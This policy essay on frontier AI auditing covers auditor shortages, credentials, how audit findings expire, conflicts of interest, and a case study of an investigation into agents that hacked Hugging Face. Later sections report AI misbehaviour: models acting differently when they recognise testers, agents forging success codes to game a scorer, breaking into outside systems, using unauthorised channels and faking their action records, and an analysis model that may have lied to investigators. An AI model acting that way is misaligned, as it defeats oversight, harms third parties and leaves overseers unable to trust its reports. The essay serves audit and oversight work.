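Suppose a thorough audit takes 14 person-years per developer each year. That could mean 14 specialists working for a year, one for each of 14 roles under Chiodo's rule. It could also mean two person-years, the size of Apollo's pilot, for each of the four kinds of risk in *Frontier AI Auditing*, plus six person-years for governance, hardware, coordination and reporting. The four kinds of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. At AVERI's rate, the audit would cost about $6.4 million, which is closer to the estimates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 than to the minimum for AAL-2.

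Auditing six developers, the number that signed the White House accord, would take 84 person-years, which the existing specialists could just about manage. Auditing fifteen would take 210, more than twice the supply. The number of developers could approach fifteen if it included companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral as well as the leading Chinese developers.

| Assumption changed | Supply | Needed for 6 developers | Needed for 15 developers |
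|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 84 | 210 |
| 200 specialists instead of 300 | 64 | 84 | 210 |
| 20% of time free instead of 40% | 48 | 84 | 210 |
| 40% of free time lost to conflicts instead of 20% | 72 | 84 | 210 |
| 2 person-years per audit instead of 14 | 96 | 12 | 30 |
| 28 person-years per audit instead of 14 | 96 | 168 | 420 |

The number of auditors needed depends most on the size of each audit. Plausible sizes differ more than tenfold, and if audits are small, there is no shortage, even with 15 developers. If policymakers require "an audit" without saying how thorough it must be, developers can avoid a shortage by asking for smaller audits.

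The number of developers has the next largest effect, followed by the share of time free for audits. That share matters more than conflicts of interest, at least within these ranges: halving the free time halves the supply, while doubling the loss to conflicts cuts it by only a quarter. The row with 200 specialists is probably more realistic for companies that want to hire an auditor, since a large part of the 300 works for governments. On that assumption, even six thorough audits would exceed the supply.

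Totals like these also hide shortages of particular skills, which a firm can't make up for with extra software engineers. If 15 of the 300 specialists were biologists, they could offer 4.8 person-years of auditing on the same assumptions. Split evenly, that would give six developers almost ten months of a biologist's time each, or 15 developers less than four months each.

Timing makes the shortage worse, because developers have rarely given outside testers more than a few weeks with a model before its release, and sometimes only days. Auditors who are idle in March can't use that time to test models that three companies might release at once in August. OpenAI's pilots have already brought in four of the field's specialist organisations at the same time, while five other signatories of the accord need auditors by the end of December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment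 Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks on site starting in early December and intends to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, which could further limit the choice of auditors.

AI tools may let each auditor do more, but they may also give developers more to audit.

### How weak demand and a shortage can coexist

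Most companies apparently don't want audits, although a shortage of auditors suggests that many do. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (2026), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, finds that demand for independent assurance is lower than its value warrants. Organisations buy it mainly because of regulation, legal liability or market expectations, and few do so where these pressures are weak.

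The shortage and the weak demand partly concern different auditors. A certification firm may have auditors with spare time because few companies want an outside check of their recruitment software, but those auditors can't test whether a frontier model can design a virus.

At the frontier, demand doesn't always bring money either. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses free access to their models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. This protects their independence, but they depend on donors for the money to hire more people, even when developers request more work. Apollo Research is more commercial. In January it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its legal charter, and cited quickly growing demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo was explaining a decision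 to expand, so it had a reason to describe the market favourably, but OpenAI's pilots suggest that it was right about the handful of developers it serves.

Weak demand today also causes shortages later because firms put off training auditors. This may happen under the EU's AI Act. When a law such as the one in Illinois then sets a starting date, several developers need the same few auditors in the same year.

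Buyers who can't judge quality make this worse. If a careful audit and a superficial one produce similar certificates, a company has little reason to pay for the careful one, and good auditors earn too little to expand. Partnership on AI expects demand to rise as the quality of assurance improves and people learn more about AI's risks.

Some people hope that insurers will break this circle by charging less for audited systems or refusing to cover unaudited ones. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after running policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune that several things could encourage developers to hire auditors, and the article discusses insurance as one of them. Partnership on AI is more cautious. It says that insurers need a better developed assurance industry before they can do this, and that they will mainly cover legal liability, which excludes many of the harms people worry about from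 AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI from their policies. Insurance is therefore more likely to follow the growth of auditing than to start it in the next few years.

Legislation could create demand faster. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have outside experts evaluate whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The August article in Fortune argued that this would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, cybersecurity researchers and eventually insurers. That is plausible, since few people will start an auditing firm without customers. But a law that demands more thorough audits than anyone can supply would encourage auditors to cut corners. No legislature currently has figures on how much auditing capacity exists and how good it is. *Frontier AI Auditing*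 recommends public reports on both at least once a quarter, so that legislators can raise their demands as the supply grows.

### Ways to train and recruit more auditors

Professional bodies are the most familiar way to build a workforce. The UK Cyber Security Council is a model for Britain's planned consortium for AI assurance, which is to write a code of ethics and a skills framework. The Council set a common standard of competence and defined specialisms within cybersecurity, so employers can see what a good practitioner should know and beginners can see what to study. BCS, the British professional body for computing, has already called for people who work in AI assurance to be registered. Credentials should help the broad industry more than the frontier, because they make it easier to hire a competent auditor of recruitment software but don't increase the number of biologists who understand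 language models.

Individuals can already earn certificates in AI management systems, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate scheme for frontier auditors with several tiers. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Organisations could gain accreditation by employing enough people with these credentials and running a sound quality-management system. People without credentials could still do technical work on an audit, which would let newcomers learn on the job. The design suits a field in which no one is expert in every specialty. However, it would need examiners, and for the first few years they would have to come from the same few hundred people needed to do the audits.

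Universities may be the quickest source of extra technical staff. Many doctoral students and researchers already have the skills to test models and could use the income. If 200 of them worked one day a week, they would add 40 person-years, which is more than 40% of the supply in the estimate above. They would still need supervision and training in confidentiality and evidence. Some would also hope to work at an AI company after their degree, which might make them reluctant to offend one.

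Accounting and security firms could add far more auditors. They already employ people who examine records, interview staff and try to break into computer systems, and an organisation such as Apollo or Transluce could test the model. The firms could form a consortium, or one could lead and hire the others. This would free the few specialists in model behaviour from work that others can do. One risk is that no one takes responsibility for the whole audit. Another is that a large firm signs a report whose most important findings came from a subcontractor it couldn't properly supervise. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that lead auditors sign their findings personally, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing.

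Public money is useful but so far modest. The UK government has promised £11 million through its AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications planned for spring 2026. At AVERI's costs, that would pay for about 30 person-years. The fund is meant for new tools and methods rather than salaries, so its effect will depend on whether the tools save auditors time. Four teams in an earlier British competition shared just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias. METR also receives some public money through a donation from Britain's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. Such direct support probably adds more frontier auditing capacity in the short term, since METR already knows whom it would like to hire.

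The quickest gains will probably come from combining these last three sources. Consortia would supply people for governance and security, universities would supply technical staff, and public money or donations would pay for specialists whom developers shouldn't pay. Professional credentials will take longer, and some critics think introducing them too soon could do harm.

### The case against professionalising early

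Some of the most useful checks on AI have come from academics and campaign groups with no auditing licence, who have audited algorithms for years, often without the owner's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the impact of this work as significant. A profession that required a degree, an examination and several years at an approved firm would exclude many of these people. It might also favour auditors from large companies, which can afford the fees, and leave out people who understand how a system affects its users because they use it themselves.

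A credential can also entrench poor methods. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Auditors trained to pass an exam on such tools would learn to repeat the mistakes. Frontier methods also change quickly. In May 2026 Apollo Research wrote that evaluations of today's models cannot predict what the next generation will do, and that it had changed its own research accordingly. A syllabus on scheming written a year earlier would already have needed rewriting.

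These are good reasons to delay compulsory licences, but weaker reasons to have no credentials at all. Buyers who can't judge an auditor's work need some sign of competence, and without credentials they are likely to rely on a famous name. The British government's plan to begin with a voluntary code of ethics is a sensible middle course, because rules about honesty, confidentiality and conflicts of interest go out of date much more slowly than test methods. A later examination could assess whether candidates can design a sound test and recognise a bad one, rather than whether they remember a particular procedure.

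Outside critics need a different kind of protection. An AI company's terms of service can allow it to suspend a researcher's account for trying to make its model misbehave, even if the researcher intends to report the fault. Companies could fix this by publicly permitting good-faith testing and promising not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who find security flaws. A state could then require a credential for signing formal audits while leaving anyone free to test products the public uses.

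## Keeping audits current as models change

Even the best-qualified auditor can only describe the system they were shown, and the AI company may change it the following week. An accurate audit report can therefore soon be out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

### Why findings expire

The most obvious reason an audit goes out of date is a new version of the model. Auditors can't assume that the new version will behave like the last one, or even that it will continue a trend. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested several versions of the same models for one unusual behavior and found that it didn't increase or decrease steadily with release date.

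A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, adds a logged-in user's email address to the text the model reads. To make their experiments repeatable, Zhong and colleagues had to use a single version of the tool and tell the model that the date was always 16 June 2026. Customers usually get the current version, so an update to the tool alone can invalidate an audit of a coding agent.

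Companies adjust safeguards too, for example by loosening a filter that blocks too many harmless questions. New tools can matter more, since a chat model that could only describe a cyberattack might be able to carry one out once it can run code. Sometimes the software stays the same while its use changes, as when a hospital starts answering patients with a model that auditors tested as a writing assistant.

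The validity periods of most audits have little to do with how models change. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates last three years, EU certificates for biometric systems can last four, and New York City and Illinois use yearly cycles. Three years is defensible for a management system, because a company seldom changes how it assigns responsibility suddenly, but it would be far too long for a claim about what a chatbot will say.

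Frontier evaluators get a few days or weeks with a model that may then be on sale for months. More time before release would improve their first report but wouldn't keep it current.

### Matching the check to the speed of change

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checking each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Governance, safety culture and information security change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth every six or twelve months. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review of whether the company's controls worked and its decisions were sound. Software would continuously monitor the model's everyday behaviour, its settings and how people use it, and alert the auditors if the system departed from what they had certified.

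The proposal would reserve scarce specialists for when they are needed. A biologist could come in when a new model is about to be released, without having to reread the company's security policy every month. But parts that usually change slowly can also change quickly, as when a company reorganises its safety team in an afternoon. Under the proposal, speed of change shouldn't be the only consideration.

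Under the proposal, certificates would also lapse when their conditions fail. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also specify which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would carry a warning or a lower grade until the auditors had completed that review. Aviation already has a similar rule, under which an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. A simpler alternative is to give certificates a short expiry date.

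The hard part is deciding which changes are large enough to reopen an audit. Financial auditors can use sums of money, since a $10,000 mistake doesn't matter in the accounts of a company worth billions. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. Suppose a model solved 10 of 50 hacking tasks during the audit and an updated version solves 12. That could easily be chance, and auditors who reopened their work for every such rise would never finish. If they waited until the model solved 25, they would probably be too late. Small changes also add up, so it makes sense to compare each update with the version the auditors examined, not with last week's.

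Auditors also need to know when a model changes. The proposal asks companies to warn them in advance, but only auditors working at AAL-2 or above check for themselves that the model they examined is the one customers are using. Two of the proposal's contributors have an interest in regular retesting because they work for AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate, which sells it. Regular retesting would still make sense for any product that changes this often.

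### A year in the life of an invented model

Suppose a frontier developer releases a chatbot called Heron 1 in January. Its auditors report that the company followed its own release rules, that Heron 1 gave no substantial help with cyberattacks, and that the model would be hard for outsiders to steal.

| Month | What changes | What happens to the January findings |
|---|---|---|
| February | The company loosens a filter that blocked harmless questions about security | The cyberattack finding needs a fresh test |
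| April | Heron 1 gains the ability to browse the web and run code | The cyberattack finding lapses, because the auditors tested only a chatbot |
| June | Heron 2 replaces Heron 1 | The release finding describes a product no longer on sale, and Heron 2 needs its own tests |
| August | A hospital group starts using Heron 2 to answer patients | Nothing lapses, but no finding ever covered medical advice |
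| September | An intruder copies internal files through a contractor's account | The auditors suspend the security finding and review the incident |
| November | The product division takes over release decisions from the safety committee | The auditors bring forward their governance review |

A customer who reads the January report in December will learn almost nothing about the product they are using. But the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could legitimately stay valid all year if the company handled each change through its usual procedures.

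The hospital's decision in August is the easiest change to miss, because the developer did nothing and the hospital may not know what the auditors left out. If the certificate listed the uses it covered, the hospital's lawyers could at least check whether the hospital's use was among them.

Keeping up with these changes doesn't necessarily require many more auditors. If four people spent three weeks on each of the reviews in April, June and September, the total would be 36 person-weeks, or less than one person-year, compared with the 14 person-years assumed earlier for a thorough audit. But the auditors would have to be available at short notice, and specialists on standby for an incident at one company can't be in the middle of auditing another.

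### Certificates with quarterly tests

A few products for ordinary AI agents already come with scheduled retests. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, and the supplier must have technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. In these tests, outsiders look for:

- harmful answers, such as dangerous advice, bias or deception
- answers outside the agent's job, such as a shopping assistant discussing politics
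- other risky behaviour on the client's own list of risks
- hallucinations, meaning statements the model has made up
- misuse of tools, such as opening restricted files or taking actions that nobody authorised.

The rest of the certificate depends more on the supplier's own controls and records. For example, a supplier has to "implement or document" guardrails to prevent catastrophic misuse. AIUC-1 may therefore be useful to a company buying a customer service agent, but it provides little information about the dangers that frontier audits are meant to assess.

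In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that adds AIUC-1 to the accountants' SOC 2 report. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027, so it is too early to know how many faults it catches.

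Quarterly tests are clearly better than annual ones because they shorten the average time between a change made on a random day and the next test from six months to about six weeks. But a supplier that replaces its model every six weeks will release eight or nine versions a year, and four tests will miss at least half of them. Testing would work better if each release also triggered a test.

Buyers can also misread the certificate. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and which agent, tools, data and model versions the audit covered. AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent", so the supplier chooses what to certify. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, plans to recognise certified suppliers in its public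 registry, where a buyer could easily mistake an old result for a current one.

Zeltser is more worried about AIUC's many roles. It wrote the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. It also accredits the auditors, whereas a separate body such as ANAB accredits ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. The first auditor AIUC accredited was Schellman, whose chief executive, Avani Desai, called the joint offering a promising step. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That gives AIUC an incentive to test properly, but only for harms the insurance covers, and a supplier could still buy the certificate without the policy.

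### Models that react to the person asking

Frequent tests are of little use if a model behaves differently under testing. According to Fortune (2025), the developer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model often understood when it was being tested. The evaluators conceded that one of their tests, for political flattery, was "somewhat clumsy".

The study by Zhong and colleagues, which Transluce published in August 2026, measured how strongly models react to who is asking. The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. For each identity, they showed Claude an email address and a short note about the user, then gave it the same 100 or so items per task.

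Claude was given four tasks. It chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would do it, estimated its chance of solving a very hard question, graded another answer out of ten, and responded to possibly harmful requests. The researchers then compared each identity's average with the average for ordinary Americans.

With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own actions and 1.5 points less confident about solving the hard questions. Its grades were 0.11 points lower. It stopped to reason 4 points more often in the dilemmas and 10 points more often for the borderline requests, but its average refusal rate did not change. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

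A few people had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. That is nearly eight standard deviations from the results for ordinary users. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but took the top five places in the ranking. The study found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment.

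The researchers repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, using Askell's name. Confidence fell in 22 models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16 after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' written reasoning did not reliably show whether they had recognised the user. GLM-4.6, an older Chinese model, mentioned recognising the user in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

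A shift of one or two points would overturn few audit findings. If a model gives dangerous help in 40% of attempts, a true figure of 41% hardly matters. The study also mostly measured what models say about themselves and how they grade, not how well they perform dangerous tasks. In a small pilot, the researchers saw no effect on some tasks with clearer answers, such as judging whether another model had cheated on a test.

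The result is still a problem for auditors because they resemble the people who cause the largest shifts. In another experiment, stating that an unknown user tested Claude for misaligned behaviour lowered its confidence and made it reason more often. These effects were sometimes larger than those of a famous name. A model that takes more care in front of auditors will look safer than it is. Many safety tests also use invented names and companies, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on real ones. Auditors can reduce the problem by preferring tasks with checkable answers and repeating them under various ordinary identities. This won't remove it, and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field."

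The wording of a test can matter far more than who runs it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked 17 text models whether they were human, using many different phrasings. When asked directly, individual models disclosed that they were AIs in 8% to 92% of their answers. The phrasing explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%.

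If auditors who test every quarter change the questions, a better score may reflect only the new wording, but if they reuse the questions, developers may learn to do well on those in particular. A reasonable compromise is to keep some questions fixed for comparison, replace the rest each time and report the two scores separately.

### What AI can do for auditors

Repeating so many tests is practical only if AI does much of the work. The study by Zhong and colleagues was an example of automated auditing. Its task with borderline requests alone produced about 34,400 responses, which an AI judge scored without seeing the user's identity. Another AI system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, read 14,066 samples of Claude's reasoning and flagged 213 that mentioned being in a test and 118 that mentioned recognising the user. Reading all the samples at five minutes each would have taken one person about 1,170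 hours.

The same study shows why auditors must test their AI judges. Claude graded identical answers slightly differently depending on who asked it to. Telling it to be more objective reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Detailed marking instructions worked better, but only three of the four sets tried eliminated the difference, and the longest did not. Hiding the user's identity from the judge, as the researchers did for the borderline requests, is simpler.

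Similarly, some accounting firms already use AI to assess risks, prepare data and flag anomalies in financial audits, the Journal of Accountancy reports. In October 2026 the AICPA published guidance for these auditors, warning that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

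False alarms are another limit. Suppose an AI checker reads 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People then have to review 1,089 conversations, made up of 90 real cases and 999 false alarms, and the checker has still missed ten dangerous ones. This is much less work than reading all 100,000, but a checker that is "90% accurate" still leaves people a lot to review. Before relying on a checker, auditors can measure its errors by testing it on records with faults they planted.

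People are better suited to some audit work for now. AI can search a million documents overnight, which weakens Chiodo's argument to Krywko that giving auditors that many is as useless as giving them none because they can't get anything done. But AI can't find a decision that nobody wrote down, while a nervous engineer may tell a trusted auditor about it. People also need to decide what the audit should cover, whether a change is large enough to reopen it, and who is right when the company disputes a finding, and someone has to sign the report and take responsibility for it.

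Automation may not make audits much cheaper. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that it will lower costs over time, but says auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the saving.

### Checking a company with its own model

For an auditor who wants AI help inside a frontier company, the most convenient model is often the company's own. It may be among the most capable available, and it already runs on the company's systems, so secret files don't have to leave them.

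A model that checks its own developer's systems may favour that developer. Zhong and colleagues cite two studies that support this worry. Finke and colleagues found that several models played down controversies about their own developers more than those about other companies. Betley and colleagues found that values such as loyalty to the developer shaped models' answers, often without being mentioned in the models' reasoning. An unbiased model could still share blind spots with the system it checks if the company trained both in similar ways. The company could also update the checker halfway through the audit.

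Each alternative has a drawback. A rival's model would be more independent, but few companies would let it read their secrets, and a rival has its own reasons to find fault. Auditors could run a downloadable model on their own computers and keep it unchanged throughout the audit, but it might be less capable. Secure computing environments could in principle let both sides keep their secrets. The non-profit OpenMined has tested one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

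The risk also depends on what the company's model is used for. A person can check every suspicious record it finds, but when it wrongly declares a record clean, the mistake goes unnoticed. Auditors should therefore have a different model go over the cleared records and read a random sample themselves. If they read 300 and find no problems, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared records are bad, which could still mean almost 1,000 bad records in 100,000.

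## How payment, access and careers tie auditors to AI companies

An auditor who finds a bad record must still be willing to report it. California and Illinois forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor who upsets a client can lose future work, access to new models or a well-paid job.

### Five ties

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer released a model before finishing one of the safety tests it had promised. The developer finished the test a week later, and the results were fine. The auditor could call this a serious breach or a minor lapse, and honest people might disagree about which it was. Five kinds of tie to the developer could push the auditor towards the milder description.

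Fees are the most obvious tie between auditors and AI companies. If one developer supplies a third of an audit firm's income, losing that client could mean laying off staff. The partner who writes the report knows this, even though this year's fee is the same whatever they write.

The hope of repeat work can influence an auditor even if it earns little from the current job. It may have charged a low price for the first audit because it expected to do the next five. The developer can put pressure on the auditor without making a threat, because it can hire another firm the next year. Illinois requires annual audits, which will give each large frontier developer regular business to award.

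Even unpaid auditors depend on developers for access. The developer decides who may test an unreleased model, for how long and with which tools. An auditor that loses a fee can look for another client, but only the developer can grant access to its next model. Without that access, an auditor has less to publish and less to show donors and recruits. An auditor might also soften a report for a public-spirited reason, for example because it fears that harsh criticism will make developers stop allowing outside testing at all.

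Shareholdings and job moves influence individual auditors. An auditor who owns shares in the developer loses money if a harsh report lowers the share price. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to seem agreeable, and one who used to work there may be judging the work of old friends. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, but California requires them only for moves from the client to the auditor.

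An auditor that also sells advice to an AI company has a stake in that company's methods. If it helped to design the company's release process, it would be criticising its own work by reporting a serious breach. A firm can also earn more from advice than from auditing, so it may see a lenient audit as a way to win consulting contracts.

These ties can bias even honest auditors. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, although they had nothing to gain by it.

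This kind of bias depends on ambiguous cases, which are common in frontier AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worries that talk of "auditing" has run ahead of the science, and that readers have to rely on opaque judgement.

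### The 15% limit on fees

The international ethics code for accountants tries to limit dependence on any one client. If a listed company or other organisation of public importance provides more than 15% of its audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm should normally have an outside accountant review the audit before giving its opinion. If the share stays above 15% for five years, the firm must usually resign.

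A firm that audited only the six developers in the White House accord would breach this 15% limit even if they all paid the same, because each would supply 16.7% of its income. A seventh equal client would bring each share down to 14.3%, but clients rarely pay equal amounts. If one developer paid twice as much as each of the others, the firm would need 13 clients to bring the largest one's share below 15%, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it.

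Competition makes the limit harder to meet. If two specialist firms split the six developers evenly, each client would supply a third of its auditor's income. Strictly applied, the rule would therefore allow at most one firm that did only frontier audits, and that firm would need nearly every developer as a client.

An auditor can also meet the limit by having enough other work. If a thorough audit costs $6.4 million, as estimated earlier, a firm would need total fees of about $43 million a year. A large accounting firm earns far more than that. A specialist with 30 staff costing $460,000 each has a budget of about $14 million, and one such audit would cover almost half of it. Unless the payer changes, the rule favours large accounting firms, which know the least about how models behave.

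It also counts only money. An evaluator that charges nothing passes automatically, however much it depends on free access.

### What evaluators accept and refuse

METR relies on donations instead of fees. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and it promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove.

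The rule on donations appears to have tightened. In an undated post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that this money made up less than half of its funding. She also admitted that METR was not immune from conflicting incentives, such as free access to models.

That access is worth a lot. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key, a kind of password that lets software use a model, and ran up three weeks of usage that would have cost about $600,000. An unnamed developer had supplied the credits for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. They probably cost the developer less, but METR would have had to raise the full price from donors to buy them.

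Other organisations, including the more commercial Apollo Research, set different limits on their ties to AI companies. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations. But its *Support us* also lists large AI companies such as Google as funders, and describes a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI created with OpenAI. Epoch AI mainly does research rather than audits, so these ties matter less than they would for METR.

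Donors can have their own agendas. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people worried about AI. Donors worried about AI might reward alarming findings, just as a client might reward reassuring ones. METR's many and varied supporters reduce this problem but don't remove it.

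### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

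Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

OpenAI then brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices from 29 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data, so they spent six days there in all. They published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

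They found that the trouble had started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours had worked out how to forge the codes that counted as proof of success. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the forged codes would probably have worked.

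The agents organised large projects to fool a check that didn't exist. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They also learned to fake parts of their records by appearing to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 records, about 7% of those they examined, although every case they found was a small, obvious test. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

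All this was embarrassing for OpenAI, but the agreement excluded several harder questions. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators therefore could not examine its agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Six of the seven agreed questions closely matched a list METR had published beforehand. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

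METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free credits for using its models, of which the investigators spent roughly $400,000. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which was more than any team could read in six days. So they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators often found its analysis unreliable and couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to explain that an agent's action was plainly malicious.

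Unlike a fee, METR could spend the credits only on the investigation, but they still gave OpenAI some control over how much work the investigators could do. When the investigators asked for a higher limit on their use of the model, OpenAI raised it from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, but a less cooperative company could have refused.

OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning in the public version of the report, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the omitted quotations. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the report.

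In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They said this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The footnote is unusually good evidence that dependence on access can influence a report even when nobody pays a fee, and it exists only because the investigators were candid.

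A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, sided with the investigators and put all the blame on OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that American air crash investigators have, required by law after serious incidents.

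### Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators

Dario Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors as his two reasons for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this.

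There is a strong case for letting evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) cites this admission as proof that a long report can be incomplete. An evaluator who works at the company and has access to its systems can look for what it left out, question the engineer who ran a test, and notice a problem months before release. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had some of these advantages, since it worked at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. But it had to request data because it couldn't get it directly from OpenAI's systems, and at first it received far fewer records than it eventually got.

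Under Amodei's terms, evaluators may publish their findings. Anthropic may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh, since a report explaining how to steal a model would help only thieves. Edwards makes a better objection, that redactions will be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one. The term "proprietary" is certainly broad.

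Her other objection, that living among the staff leads to cultural capture, has some support from banking, the precedent Amodei cites. Some bank supervisors work alongside the employees of the banks they oversee. David Beim's 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. This happened even though the supervisors had the power of the state behind them and a bank couldn't ask them to leave.

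Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

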